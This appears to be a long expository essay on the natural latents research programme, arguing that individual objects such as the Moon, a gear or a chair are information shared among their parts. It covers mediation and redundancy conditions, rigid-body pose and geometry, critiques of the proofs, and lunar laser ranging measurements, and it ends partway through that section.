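# Individual Objects as Shared Information Among Their Parts: Cohesion, Common Motion and Rigid Bodies

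## How a one-of-a-kind object can count as an abstraction

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some of the information about a thing and drops the rest. The usual examples are categories. A person's concept of a dog, for instance, keeps what dogs share, such as fur, a bark and, usually, four legs. On this view, a person forms an abstraction by noticing what many instances have in common and giving it a name.

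The picture runs into trouble with things that exist only once. Earth has one Moon. People recognise it, name it and predict where it will be next month, and their idea of it is plainly a summary, since nobody keeps track of its rocks one by one. Yet there is no crowd of Moons for the idea to summarise. ("Moons in general" is another concept, with Europa and Titan under it.)

One proposal is that the Moon is an abstraction over its own parts. Someone who has a map of the lunar surface and can see the position and orientation of one crater can work out where all the other craters are. Many parts of the Moon therefore carry the same few facts, much as many dogs carry the same facts about dogs. The parts serve as the Moon's instances, though they are all within one object rather than spread around the world like the instances of a category.

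The proposal comes from a research programme on natural latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can be sure that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another observer's model of the world. The observers could be people from different cultures, or a human and an AI system. Single objects are one of several applications, and understanding how they fit requires a little information theory.

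### What two pieces of the Moon share

Information theory counts uncertainty in bits. Someone who cannot choose between two equally likely possibilities lacks one bit, and someone facing 1,024 of them lacks ten, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right one. The general measure is entropy, written $H(X)$ for an uncertain quantity $X$; $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. The mutual information of two quantities is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

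$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Suppose an observer has a good lunar map but has lost track of the Moon, which is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 places along its path. (The Moon keeps nearly the same face toward Earth, so its place also roughly determines which way it faces.) Let $X_1$ be the state of the region around the crater Tycho and $X_2$ the state of the Sea of Tranquillity. Each state includes the region's location (ten bits) and some purely local detail, such as which of eight arrangements the loose dust is in (three bits). Each region therefore has 13 bits of entropy. Together they have 16 bits rather than 26, because the observer can use the map to work out one region's location from the other's. Their mutual information is 13 + 13 − 16 = 10 bits, which specify the Moon's place on its path.

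The probabilities in this example measure an observer's uncertainty about the Moon rather than frequencies in a population of moons, so the mathematics can apply to an object that exists only once. Wentworth and Lorell's observers are Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to whatever they do not know.

### Latents, mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain or summarise what is observed. The standard example in statistics is intelligence, which test scores reflect but do not measure directly. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay written to explain Wentworth and Lorell's work, argues that a solid object such as a ball belongs in the same class, even though people can see it. On its account, a person receives visual and perhaps tactile data, from which the brain infers "this specific ball". The inferred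 ball is far more compressed than either the data or the ball's atoms. The essay concludes that balls in general and one particular ball are both abstractions.

Most latents are useless as concepts. Wentworth and Lorell identify the useful ones by two conditions, both defined in terms of a specified set of parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$.

Mediation requires that the parts be statistically independent given the latent $\Lambda$:

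$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

Given $\Lambda$, then, one part provides no further information about another. Real cases meet this condition only approximately, so the definition allows an error $\epsilon$, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution departs from another). With two parts, the error is the information they still share given the latent, $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* likewise describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that two sets of data have in common.

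Redundancy requires that an observer be able to work out the latent from the parts separately. In the strong form any single part is enough:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Wentworth and Lorell use a photograph of a bicycle as an illustration, with small patches of the picture as the parts and the bicycle's colour as the latent. Any one patch is enough to determine the colour. The weak form requires only that the latent can still be recovered after any one part is removed, so that $H(\Lambda \mid \text{all parts except } X_i)$ stays small. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* gives the example of a biased die, where 999 rolls carry nearly as much information about the bias as 1,000 do. Many more latents satisfy the weak form, including a summary that takes 600 parts out of 1,000 to reconstruct and some synergistic information, which several parts carry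 jointly and none carries alone.

A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions, at least approximately. The lunar example shows why it takes both. Here are three candidate summaries of the two regions, with the errors in bits:

| Candidate summary | Still shared between the regions | Missing if one sees only Tycho | Missing if one sees only Tranquillity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which half of its path the Moon is on | 9 | 0 | 0 |
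| The Moon's exact place on its path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The complete state of the Tycho region | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only the Moon's place explains all the correlation among the Moon's parts without including unrelated information. The half-path summary is redundant but leaves nine bits of correlation unexplained. The complete state of Tycho mediates, but it includes three bits about dust that are unrelated to the rest of the Moon.

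Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts, and $\Lambda'$ is any latent that is redundant over the same parts, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Intuitively, if there are two parts, they can share information only through the mediator. A redundant latent is by definition present in both, so the mediator must contain it. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, and any two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information. In the approximate case, the result holds to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

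Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose one observer wants a guarantee that its latent can be computed from whatever latent a second observer uses. The second observer might use $X_1$ itself, which is a valid mediator because, given $X_1$, there is no uncertainty left in $X_1$ for $X_2$ to reduce. Or it might use $X_2$. The first observer's latent must therefore be computable from either part alone, which is the strong redundancy condition. Applied to the Moon, the theorem implies that if two observers make the same predictions about the two regions, and their models fully account for the correlation between them, then both models must include the Moon's position, even if they differ in other ways. The theorem assumes that the two observers already agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

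### Three coin flips, and a thousand

Many collections have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical essay from the same programme, gives the example of three flips of a coin of unknown bias. The obvious candidate is the bias, which mediates between the flips because someone who knew it would learn nothing about one flip from the others. But no single flip comes close to determining the bias, since a flip has only two outcomes and the bias could be anything between 0 and 1.

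No other candidate meets both conditions. An observer can work out at most one bit from the first flip alone, so the candidate would have to be very nearly the first flip itself. The first flip fails redundancy because, if every bias was equally likely beforehand, a head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second only from a half to two thirds. That leaves about 0.92 of a bit of uncertainty about either flip given the other. It also fails mediation, because the chance of a head on the third flip is two thirds after one head and three quarters after two, so the second flip still gives information about the third when the first is known. An empty summary fails mediation as well, because the flips are correlated.

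Suppose the coin is flipped 1,000 times, with the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other. The bias still mediates exactly between the parts, but now either batch alone gives a reasonable estimate of it, with a standard error of about two percentage points if the coin is nearly fair. The bias is therefore a natural latent over the two batches, to roughly that precision.

The coin is the same in both cases, but the parts differ in size. The approximation gets gradually worse as the parts get smaller, and with three flips it is useless. Similarly, the position and tilt of a mountain range determine the Moon's orientation, but the position of a single atom does not. Calling an object a natural latent "over its parts" therefore means little unless we specify the parts.

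Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper makes the same point with a die, though a little loosely. It observes that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, and says this approximately satisfies the redundancy condition, but its formal definition requires a single roll to be enough. The paper then notes that the proven error bound grows with the number of parts, and recommends using two blocks of 500 rolls instead, which fixes both problems.

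The paper also includes a worked example of the errors. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails), and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very close to fair, the two medians will agree. Averaged over all biases, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins within about three percentage points of fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

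### From a spinning gear to a wooden chair

The programme began with a conjecture from John Wentworth, which *Natural Abstraction*, the subject's index page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appeared, quotes from a 2021 post. The conjecture is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same low-dimensional summaries. This wording does not favour categories over individual objects.

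In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth compares a category, pencils, with a single object, a gear spinning in a gearbox. Someone who does not know that pencils have graphite cores can learn it from any one pencil and apply it to the others. Similarly, an observer can estimate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal and use it to predict the motion of any other patch. Wentworth argues that both abstractions are good because the same information is available in many places and applies in many places, whether those places are separate pencils or patches of one gear.

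Wentworth makes "available in many places" exact with a procedure called resampling, which picks one part at random, discards its value, and draws a new value from the probabilities that the remaining parts imply. Information that survives many repetitions is redundant. His simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is perfect, each can always be restored from the other. If it is wrong one time in ten, each round has roughly a 20 percent chance of losing the original result, and practically nothing remains of it after a hundred rounds. An imperfect copy is therefore not enough in the long run, but the gear's rotation survives because so many patches carry it at once. By the end of the essay, Wentworth has worked out the single gear at what he calls a physicist's level of rigour and left the many pencils for a later occasion, whereas one would expect the reverse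 order if individuals were the hard case.

Two later LessWrong posts, dated 27 December 2023 (the mathematics) and 20 March 2024 (*The Concepts*), introduced the term "natural latent". The second gives the fullest account of individual objects, in a short passage on a wooden chair. The chair has two natural latents. One is its position and orientation, which its parts share at any moment. The other is its geometry, the fixed distances between its parts, which the chair's states at different times share. *The Concepts* suggests that having both latents in some sense makes the chair a coherent thing, and that treating it as one object becomes less useful as the assumptions behind the latents fail. In a later dialogue, *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth proposes that the same pair, called "geometry + trajectory", should also pick out eddies in a moving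 fluid.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, by the same author as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, argues that the programme relies on a few stock examples and does too little to distinguish a category from an instance. It proposes paired test cases: balls as a category and a particular ball named Bluey; dogs in general and a particular (fictitious) dog named Fido. The criticism is fair for dogs, since Wentworth and Lorell discuss them almost entirely as a category. But the gear and the chair are already individuals, and they suggest treating Bluey as a summary of what its own pieces have in common. The essay does not take that step, and says it has not yet started on parts and composition.

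Wentworth has since stated the idea more generally. In *Specialization is a driver of natural ontology*, he writes that many good objects are good partly because some property is approximately the same across all their parts, given time to settle. A pencil's parts share a rotational velocity, a squirrel's share a genome, and the water in a cup has the same chemical composition throughout.

### Shared information, membership and persistence

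"What makes the Moon one object?" runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them can easily pass for evidence on another.

The theory of natural latents directly addresses what information an object's parts share. For the Moon, it is the Moon's position and orientation, or pose. People can still disagree about which shared information matters. One reader of Wentworth's post rejected the squirrel example, arguing that people would still see one animal if its legs turned out to belong to a different species, so long as the whole moved and fed itself as a unit.

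The theorems do not solve the problem of individuation, which is how to decide which parts belong to an object, because they start from a given list of parts. The descent stage of an Apollo lander left on the Moon shares the Moon's pose as fully as any boulder does, yet most people would deny that it is part of the Moon. The account also risks circularity: if the Moon is whatever its parts have in common, one seems to need the Moon in order to collect the parts. *The Concepts* responds to the parallel worry about dogs by pointing to clustering algorithms, which guess the members of a group, compute a summary from them, reassign the members to fit the summary, and repeat until nothing changes. These algorithms usually settle on one of a small number of answers. The same method could work for the pieces of a single body, with pose as the summary, though it would include the lander along with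 the boulders.

The chair's pose can't identify it as the same object later, because pose changes from minute to minute. Its geometry lasts, but two chairs from one production line have the same geometry, so a match in shape between today and tomorrow does not establish that one chair has persisted. It is also unclear how much change an object can survive. Another reader of Wentworth's post asked what happens when a phone explodes and people start calling it debris instead of a phone, and doubted that the loss of rigid motion was the whole explanation.

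## The mathematical argument for rigid bodies

The wooden chair has two natural latents, its pose and its geometry, which both follow from elementary mechanics. If the parts of a body keep constant distances from one another, the body can move in only six independent ways, however many parts it has. The argument then uses probability to determine how much an observer can learn about one part from another.

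### From 3N coordinates to six numbers

A complete description of a body made of N points takes 3N numbers, three coordinates for each point. If all the distances between the points are constant, fewer numbers are enough, and we can count them by placing the points one at a time. The first point can go anywhere, which takes three numbers. The second must lie on a sphere around the first, which takes two, like latitude and longitude. The third, chosen off the line through the first two, must keep its distance from both, so it can only lie on a circle around that line, which takes one. A fourth point has at most two possible places, which are mirror images of each other, and it can't jump between them while the body moves, so it needs no more numbers. The same is true of every later point, so the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

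A body of 1,000 points therefore has 3,000 coordinates but only six ways to move. The other 2,994 numbers describe its shape. In symbols, the position of part $i$ is

$$r_i = R + Q\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the part's place on an unchanging plan of the body, $R$ is the position of a reference point such as the centre, and $Q$ is the rotation that lines the plan up with the body. $Q$ is a table of nine numbers, but its columns must have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and those six conditions leave three free numbers. $R$ and $Q$ together are the pose. The plan contains the geometry, plus one bit for handedness, since a left glove and a right glove can have exactly the same internal distances.

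### Moving together at different speeds

People say that the parts of a rigid body "move together", which suggests that they all have the same velocity. They do only if the body isn't turning. In general the velocity of part $i$ is

$$v_i = V + \omega \times (r_i - R)$$

Here $V$ is the velocity of the reference point. The angular velocity $\omega$ is an arrow along the axis of rotation, with length equal to the rate of turning. The cross product gives a velocity at right angles to both that axis and the line from the reference point to the part. The formula follows from the one for position because the plan never changes, so only $R$ and $Q$ can change, and a rotation can change only by a further small turn about some axis. Subtracting the velocities of two parts gives $v_i - v_j = \omega \times (r_i - r_j)$, which is at right angles to the line joining them, so the distance between them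 stays the same.

The parts of a rigid body share $V$ and $\omega$, but each part's own velocity depends on where in the body it is. The differences in velocity are easy to miss in the Moon, which orbits at about one kilometre per second and turns once in 27.3 days, carrying a point on its equator around at about 4.6 metres per second. The middle of the near side therefore travels around Earth at about 1,019 metres per second and the middle of the far side at about 1,028. The differences are obvious in a turning gear, where the teeth move fast while the metal beside the axle hardly moves.

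An observer can't work out $V$ and $\omega$ from the velocity of a single point, since that velocity has three components and $V$ and $\omega$ have six in total. A patch of some width is enough in principle, because its points move at slightly different velocities. The gear is an unusually easy case because its axle rules out five of the six ways to move, so an observer who knows how far a point is from the centre can work out the rotation rate from the point's speed alone.

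### Pose across parts, geometry across times

To turn the mechanics into a claim about latents, add a small wobble $u_i$ to each part of the chair:

$$r_i = R + Q\,s_i + u_i$$

Suppose the parts are small blocks of wood, each with its own position and orientation. Someone who has the plan of the chair and sees one block can read $Q$ off the block's orientation, then subtract $Q\,s_i$ from its position to find $R$. The pose is therefore redundant over the blocks, up to the wobble. Given the pose, only the wobbles remain unknown, so if the wobbles are independent of one another, the pose also mediates between the blocks.

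The pose is a natural latent over the parts only for an observer who already knows the object's geometry. For example, a person who sees one leg of an unfamiliar chair in the dark can't tell where the back is.

For the geometry, the "parts" are instead the whole chair on Monday and the whole chair on Friday. An observer can measure all the internal distances on either day, which satisfies redundancy. Mediation requires that, once the observer knows the chair's shape, its position on Monday doesn't help predict its position on Friday. That is reasonable if people often move the chair, as in a busy kitchen, but not if it sits in a locked attic, which is why the essay on the chair specifies sufficiently separated times.

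The simple division into a lasting geometry and a forgettable pose suits furniture, even the attic chair, better than it suits the Moon. Astronomers can predict the Moon's position far ahead, so two snapshots that include its velocity have its orbit in common as well as its shape. A latent that mediates between them has to include the orbit.

Together the two latents greatly shorten the description. A hundred snapshots of a body with 1,000 parts contain 300,000 coordinates. Storing the geometry once and the pose a hundred times takes only 2,994 + 600 = 3,594 numbers. Neither latent achieves this alone, since the geometry is nearly as long as one complete snapshot and the pose is useless without the geometry.

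### The gear, one patch at a time

The argument so far assumes rigidity. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth instead starts with patches of metal that interact only with their neighbours, and tries to show that distant patches can share no information except what the resampling procedure preserves.

Let each variable be the positions and velocities of the atoms in one patch of a spinning gear. Resampling a patch gives its atoms new thermal jitter, but their average motion still fits the gear's rotation, which the rest of the gear determines. After every patch has been resampled many times, the original jitter is gone and the rotation remains.

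Wentworth imagines patches a few nanometres across, each with a hundred or so atoms, and says that one patch gives a reasonably precise estimate of the rotation. A quick check suggests that such a patch is too small. At room temperature, an iron atom jitters at about 200 metres per second in any one direction, so the average over 100 atoms is still off by about 20 metres per second. The rim of a gear with a five-centimetre radius, turning 1,000 times a minute, moves at only about 5 metres per second. Estimating the rim speed to within one percent from a single snapshot takes about 16 million atoms, or a cube of iron some 60 nanometres wide. That cube is still a tiny piece of the gear, and the resampling step works with either patch size because it draws on all the other patches at once.

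The information lasts longer when more parts carry it. Wentworth illustrates this with repeated measurements of the length of a stick. Each round draws a new length based on the average of the measurements, then new measurements based on that length. With a million measurements, each accurate to a millimetre, the length and the average each shift by only about a thousandth of a millimetre per round. These shifts are random and partly cancel, so the length takes about 500,000 rounds to drift by a millimetre, compared with about five rounds when there are ten measurements.

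The argument about distance uses nested layers around one patch in the gear. Each layer, which statisticians call a Markov blanket, separates what is inside it from what is outside, so any influence from the central patch has to pass through every layer in turn. The information about the central patch therefore can't increase from one layer to the next, and since it can't go below zero, it must level off. Once it has, each layer passes on essentially all the information it receives. Wentworth argues that this is possible only for quantities that one could calculate exactly from any single layer, such as the gear's rotation, but not the vibrations of particular atoms.

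Resampling preserves any quantity of this kind, because the other layers still determine it when one layer loses a patch. Any information that distant patches share must therefore be among the quantities that resampling preserves, so distant patches are independent given all of those quantities. If the rotation is the only quantity preserved, distant patches are independent given the rotation.

Wentworth presents these steps as proof sketches. He warns that they take infinite limits carelessly and expects them to contain subtle errors. One difficulty is that the order of the limits matters. In the stick example, the length survives forever if the number of measurements goes to infinity first, but nothing survives if the number of rounds does.

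Erik, Leon and Lawrence examined the programme's mathematics in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review from March 2023. They fully prove one version of the argument about layers, which Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem and which holds in the limit of infinitely many layers. They could only sketch the link between that theorem and resampling, and say they can't be sure that a proof exists. The weakest step is Wentworth's claim that patches still interact only with their neighbours after conditioning on everything that survives resampling. His argument that distant patches are independent relies on this claim, but he told the reviewers that his proof sketch for it was incorrect and that the claim itself might be wrong.

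The reviewers also object to the use of infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases the information about it long before it could reach another galaxy, so the rotation isn't an abstraction in the infinite limit. Their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, uses the Telephone Theorem as a case study in separating what a theorem implies from the claims that surround it.

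These gaps matter less for rigid bodies than one might expect. If a body obeys the equation with independent wobbles, its pose mediates between its parts, and no infinite limit is necessary. There is still no proof that matter with only local interactions should end up with one small set of shared facts. That part of the argument would extend to things that aren't rigid.

### How much two noisy parts share

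Suppose that an observer knows where a body is only to within about a kilometre, and that each part of the body shows its position with an error of about a metre. Let both uncertainties follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\tau$ = 1,000 metres for the position and $\sigma$ = 1 metre for the errors, and let the errors of different parts be independent. The readings from two parts then have a correlation of $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, and their mutual information is

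$$I(X_1;X_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2) \approx 9.5 \text{ bits}$$

The true position is a perfect mediator between the two readings because, once it is known, only their independent errors are left, and these share no information.

Redundancy is more troublesome. The true position is a number with endless decimals, and no reading with an error of a metre can supply them all. Wentworth and Lorell require a single part to determine the latent almost completely, and the exact position fails that test by an unlimited number of bits. Rounding it off helps, at a price:

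| Latent | Still shared between the parts (bits) | Missing if one sees a single part (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 0 | unlimited |
| Position to the nearest 1 m | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| Position to the nearest 5 m | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Position to the nearest 100 m | 4.1 | 0.03 |

Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to recover from one part, but the latent then explains less of what the parts share. Rounding to five metres is a fair compromise, with an error of about half a bit on each condition, compared with the 9.5 bits the parts share to begin with.

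Another option is to relax the definition. With a "stochastic" natural latent, one part only has to give nearly as good an estimate of the latent as all the parts together, so the latent need not be computable from that part. In this example, a second reading improves on the first by half a bit, and N readings improve on it by about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits. In a numerical test from the same programme, with 24 noisy readings, a single reading fell short by 2.14 bits, while 23 readings did so by only 0.03 bits.

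The proofs in the 2025 paper use the strict definition, so it matters whether the relaxed one is equivalent. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, describes an attempt with Jeremy Gillen to prove that every stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one that is almost as good, and calls this unproven. *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural*, as its title indicates, claims that the implication holds. Harwood does prove the more modest result that if a latent can be computed from two parts together, knowing one part leaves no more uncertainty about the latent than about the other part.

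### How large a part has to be

Position is easier to determine than orientation. Suppose an observer surveys a patch of lunar ground one metre wide and locates its edges to within a millimetre. The measured height of one edge relative to the other may then be off by a millimetre, which is an error of about 0.001 radian in the tilt of the patch. The far side of the Moon is about 3,475 kilometres away through the centre, so the observer's estimate of where the opposite point lies could be off by about 3.5 kilometres.

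The error at the far side is the surveying error multiplied by the width of the Moon and divided by the width of the patch. With the same millimetre accuracy, surveying a patch 3.5 kilometres wide would locate the far side to within a metre. Surveying the crater Tycho, about 85 kilometres wide, would locate it to within about four centimetres. So one can find the rest of the Moon from one crater, partly because craters are big. Surveying only a boulder would leave a much larger error.

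Halving the patch reduces the information it gives about each of the three orientation angles by one bit. The theory gives the error for any part size but no criterion for choosing one.

### Vibration and heat

The small vibrations of a real chair's parts are not independent. If someone knocks on the seat, the whole frame rings, and an observer could use the vibration of one leg to predict that of another even if they knew the pose exactly. Heat also spreads from one part to the next. The essay on the chair acknowledges this and claims independence only "under that mental model", in which the small vibrations of different parts are unrelated. To account for these effects, it proposes calling the pose a natural latent over the parts *given* the acoustics and the temperature.

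Conditioning on background facts is ordinary practice in statistics, but here the background has to be limited. If it can include anything the parts share apart from their pose, then the pose will mediate in any object, even a non-rigid one such as a jellyfish. The claim has content only if the background is short, or if the pose accounts for most of the shared information without it.

By the formula for two readings, two parts share 1.2 bits beyond the pose if their wobbles have a correlation of 0.9, and less than a hundredth of a bit if the correlation is 0.1. The pose accounts for 9.5 bits, so even the ringing chair is mostly a rigid body. The rigid-body description gets gradually worse as the wobbles grow or become more alike. How far real bodies depart from rigidity must be measured.

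### What the probabilities are about

All these quantities depend on a probability distribution, but there is only one Moon and its motion is nearly predictable, so it is unclear where that distribution comes from. One topic of AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) is the origin of probabilities in a deterministic universe. A reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* objected that there is probably no real randomness in the world for resampling to draw on, so the probabilities must belong to an observer. The abstractions must then depend on the observer too, and it is hard to see what makes them natural.

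One option is to define the probabilities over times, so that they are real frequencies and don't depend on any observer's uncertainty. At a moment chosen at random from the past century, the Moon could be anywhere along its orbit, but the positions of Tycho and the Sea of Tranquillity would always match. This works for the pose but not for the geometry. A body's shape is the same at every moment, so it has zero entropy over times, and two snapshots share no information about it. For the geometry to be a latent, there has to be some uncertainty about which shape the body has.

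That leaves the observer's uncertainty as the simplest interpretation on which the chair has both its latents. Oddly, the amount of information the parts share then depends on who is looking. In the example with two readings, the parts share 9.5 bits for someone whose initial uncertainty is 1,000 times the reading error, 2.8 bits if it is ten times the error, and 0.2 bits if the two are equal. They share nothing for someone with a perfect almanac, who already knows the body's position. In every other case, the parts have the same thing in common, which is the body's position.

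Wentworth instead starts from a "God's eye" model of the whole world. When another reader asked why he didn't define abstractions as ingredients in models that make good predictions, he answered that he works within this model and expects an agent in that world to be able to make useful measurements only of the model's natural abstractions. This moves the probabilities from the agent to the model without explaining where they come from. He gave Erik and colleagues a more specific suggestion, based on the shortest computer programs that would output the complete state of the universe. Several programs may be almost equally short, with the same structure but slightly different values for some internal variable, and the uncertainty about a latent would be the spread among those values. On this view, the Moon's pose counts as a real feature because a program that stores it is much shorter than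 one that lists every rock separately, as the reduction from 300,000 numbers to 3,594 illustrates.

Observers can also differ in what they can sense, and Wentworth agreed in a later conversation that this could give them different summaries. He expects generally intelligent agents to overcome this, since they can pick up almost any natural abstraction once they have a use for it. Differences in what observers want seem to matter less, because someone who cares about a single grain of lunar dust still needs the Moon's pose to find it.

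### The choice of parts

The most damaging objection is that the redundancy between particles depends on the variables used to describe them. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Anyone who sees one particle learns something about the other, so the pair contains redundant information. But physicists also routinely describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy is gone.

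The average and difference of the two noisy readings contain exactly the same information as the readings themselves, since one can recover the readings from them, but the average and difference are statistically independent of each other. Replacing the readings with this pair therefore reduces the shared information from 9.5 bits to zero without any change in the body.

This is especially awkward for rigid bodies. The standard description replaces a body's 3N coordinates with six for its pose and 3N − 6 for its shape. Each fact about the pose then appears only once, in its own variable, and is redundant with nothing else. This change of coordinates shows how little the parts can do independently, but it also removes the redundancy that was supposed to make the body an abstraction.

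Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world up, by place and time. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of five widely separated patches of spacetime into one variable, and that the information reaching an evolving creature's senses won't arrive mixed in that way. Each patch can still be described in more than one way, but this doesn't affect what information the patches share.

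One reviewer was not persuaded, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed reasonable to him, even though this combines the positions of all of them. He also pointed out that many small local changes of variables, applied in turn to overlapping regions, can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

Wentworth's argument is more convincing for bodies that people see and touch. The light that shows an observer Tycho comes from Tycho, and no eye receives the average position of all the Moon's rocks. Physicists calculate the centre of mass, usually from local observations. The tides on Earth do respond to the gravity of the Moon's mass as a whole, but a tide is a local event and gives an observer one more place from which to estimate where the Moon is. Locality favours compact parts, but it doesn't determine how large they are or which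 of them belong to the body. In the survey of the Moon, the size of the parts made the difference between four centimetres and 3.5 kilometres.

### What the 2025 theorem adds

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, which doesn't use resampling, layers or infinite limits, starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make identical predictions but share no internal structure. In the paper, two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain the correlation with entirely different latents. Alice can still be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

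The paper also gives a condition for an exact natural latent to exist. There must be some quantity that one can calculate from either part, with the same result every time:

$$f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

and the parts must be independent given its value. For a rigid body, let $f_1$ be the calculation that takes the state of one part and the plan of the body and returns the pose, and let $f_2$ be the same calculation for another part. The equation then says that the two results agree, which is just what it means for the parts to belong to one rigid body. Rigidity gives redundancy, and the independence of the wobbles gives mediation.

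Most of the work in the theorem goes into showing that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a proof in the language of entropy instead. For two parts, a mediator $\Lambda$ and a redundant latent $\Lambda'$, the result is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

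Suppose someone knows $\Lambda$, is still uncertain about $\Lambda'$, and then observes $X_1$. Their remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ is at most $H(\Lambda'|X_1)$, so it is enough to bound how much they learned about $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$. What they learned is information that $X_1$ shares with $\Lambda'$. Since $\Lambda'$ can also be computed from $X_2$, apart from an error of $H(\Lambda'|X_2)$, $X_1$ must share the same information with $X_2$, up to that error. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts share only $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$.

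For a rigid body, the theorem rules out a large class of alien descriptions. Suppose Alice records the Moon's centre and orientation, while Bob has no such concepts and records the coordinates of three craters. Bob has nine numbers, but only six can vary independently because the three distances between the craters are constant. Alice can compute her six numbers from his. The theorem covers every other scheme Bob might use, as long as it accounts for all the correlation between the observables.

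The argument also works with noise. For the body whose parts show its position to within a metre, suppose Alice's latent is the position to the nearest five metres, which has about 9.7 bits of entropy. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, it determines Alice's to within about one bit. If she rounds to the nearest 100 metres instead, her latent has 5.4 bits, and Bob's determines it to within about 0.05 bits.

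The guarantee doesn't cover a beginner and an expert who expect different things of the same two parts. It also doesn't answer the objection about the average and the difference, because the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree already on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are, so it doesn't apply if Bob divides the world into averages and differences.

Finally, the theorem is about information and doesn't account for the computation needed to use it. Erik and colleagues had raised this problem for the whole programme two years earlier, using the example of a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. If Bob stored the Moon's pose in that form, Alice's latent would still be a function of his, and the theorem would hold, but in practice she could never compute it. Wentworth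 and Lorell accept a related limit. They write that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but the agents still have to find out which of each other's words refer to which latents.

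## Measurements of shared motion in the Moon and in tectonic plates

Astronomers have timed laser pulses to the Moon since 1969, mainly to study gravity and the Moon's interior, and geodesists track the motion of tectonic plates. Their measurements show how far each body departs from rigid motion. Some of the plate studies also try to work out from motion alone which places belong together. None of the studies below set out to test whether an object is an abstraction over its parts, or calculated how much information the parts share.

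### Timing a laser pulse to the Moon

A ground station fires a laser pulse at a reflector on the Moon and times its return, about two and a half seconds later. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, after corrections for the atmosphere and relativity. A timing error of 6.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) changes the calculated distance by a millimetre. Stations usually average 5 to 15 minutes of returning photons into a single measurement, called a normal point.

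Until 2025 the targets were five arrays of small prisms. The crews of Apollo 11, 14 and 15 set up three of them, and the other two are on the Soviet rovers Lunokhod 1 and 2. A sixth reflector, NGLR-1, landed in Mare Crisium on 2 March 2025. The University of Maryland's *Very Preliminary Analysis of the First Lunar Laser Ranging (LLR) Results* reports a distance to it of 358,727.670 kilometres one day later, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.8 mm. Other reflectors on the surface serve spacecraft. *NovaMoon* (2026) lists three miniature ones that a NASA orbiter observes with its laser altimeter.

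The Moon rocks slightly as seen from Earth, which tilts the older arrays, so light returns from one end of an array before the other and smears the pulse. NGLR-1 avoids this because it is a single prism, 10 cm wide. *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP* (Bargiacchi, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs using ranges that the Grasse observatory in France took on the same day. Individual returns scattered by about 26 mm from the Apollo 15 array and 12 mm from NGLR-1. At Wettzell in Germany, the scatter from NGLR-1 was 6.5 mm, so the average of 69 returns has a statistical error of 0.78 mm.

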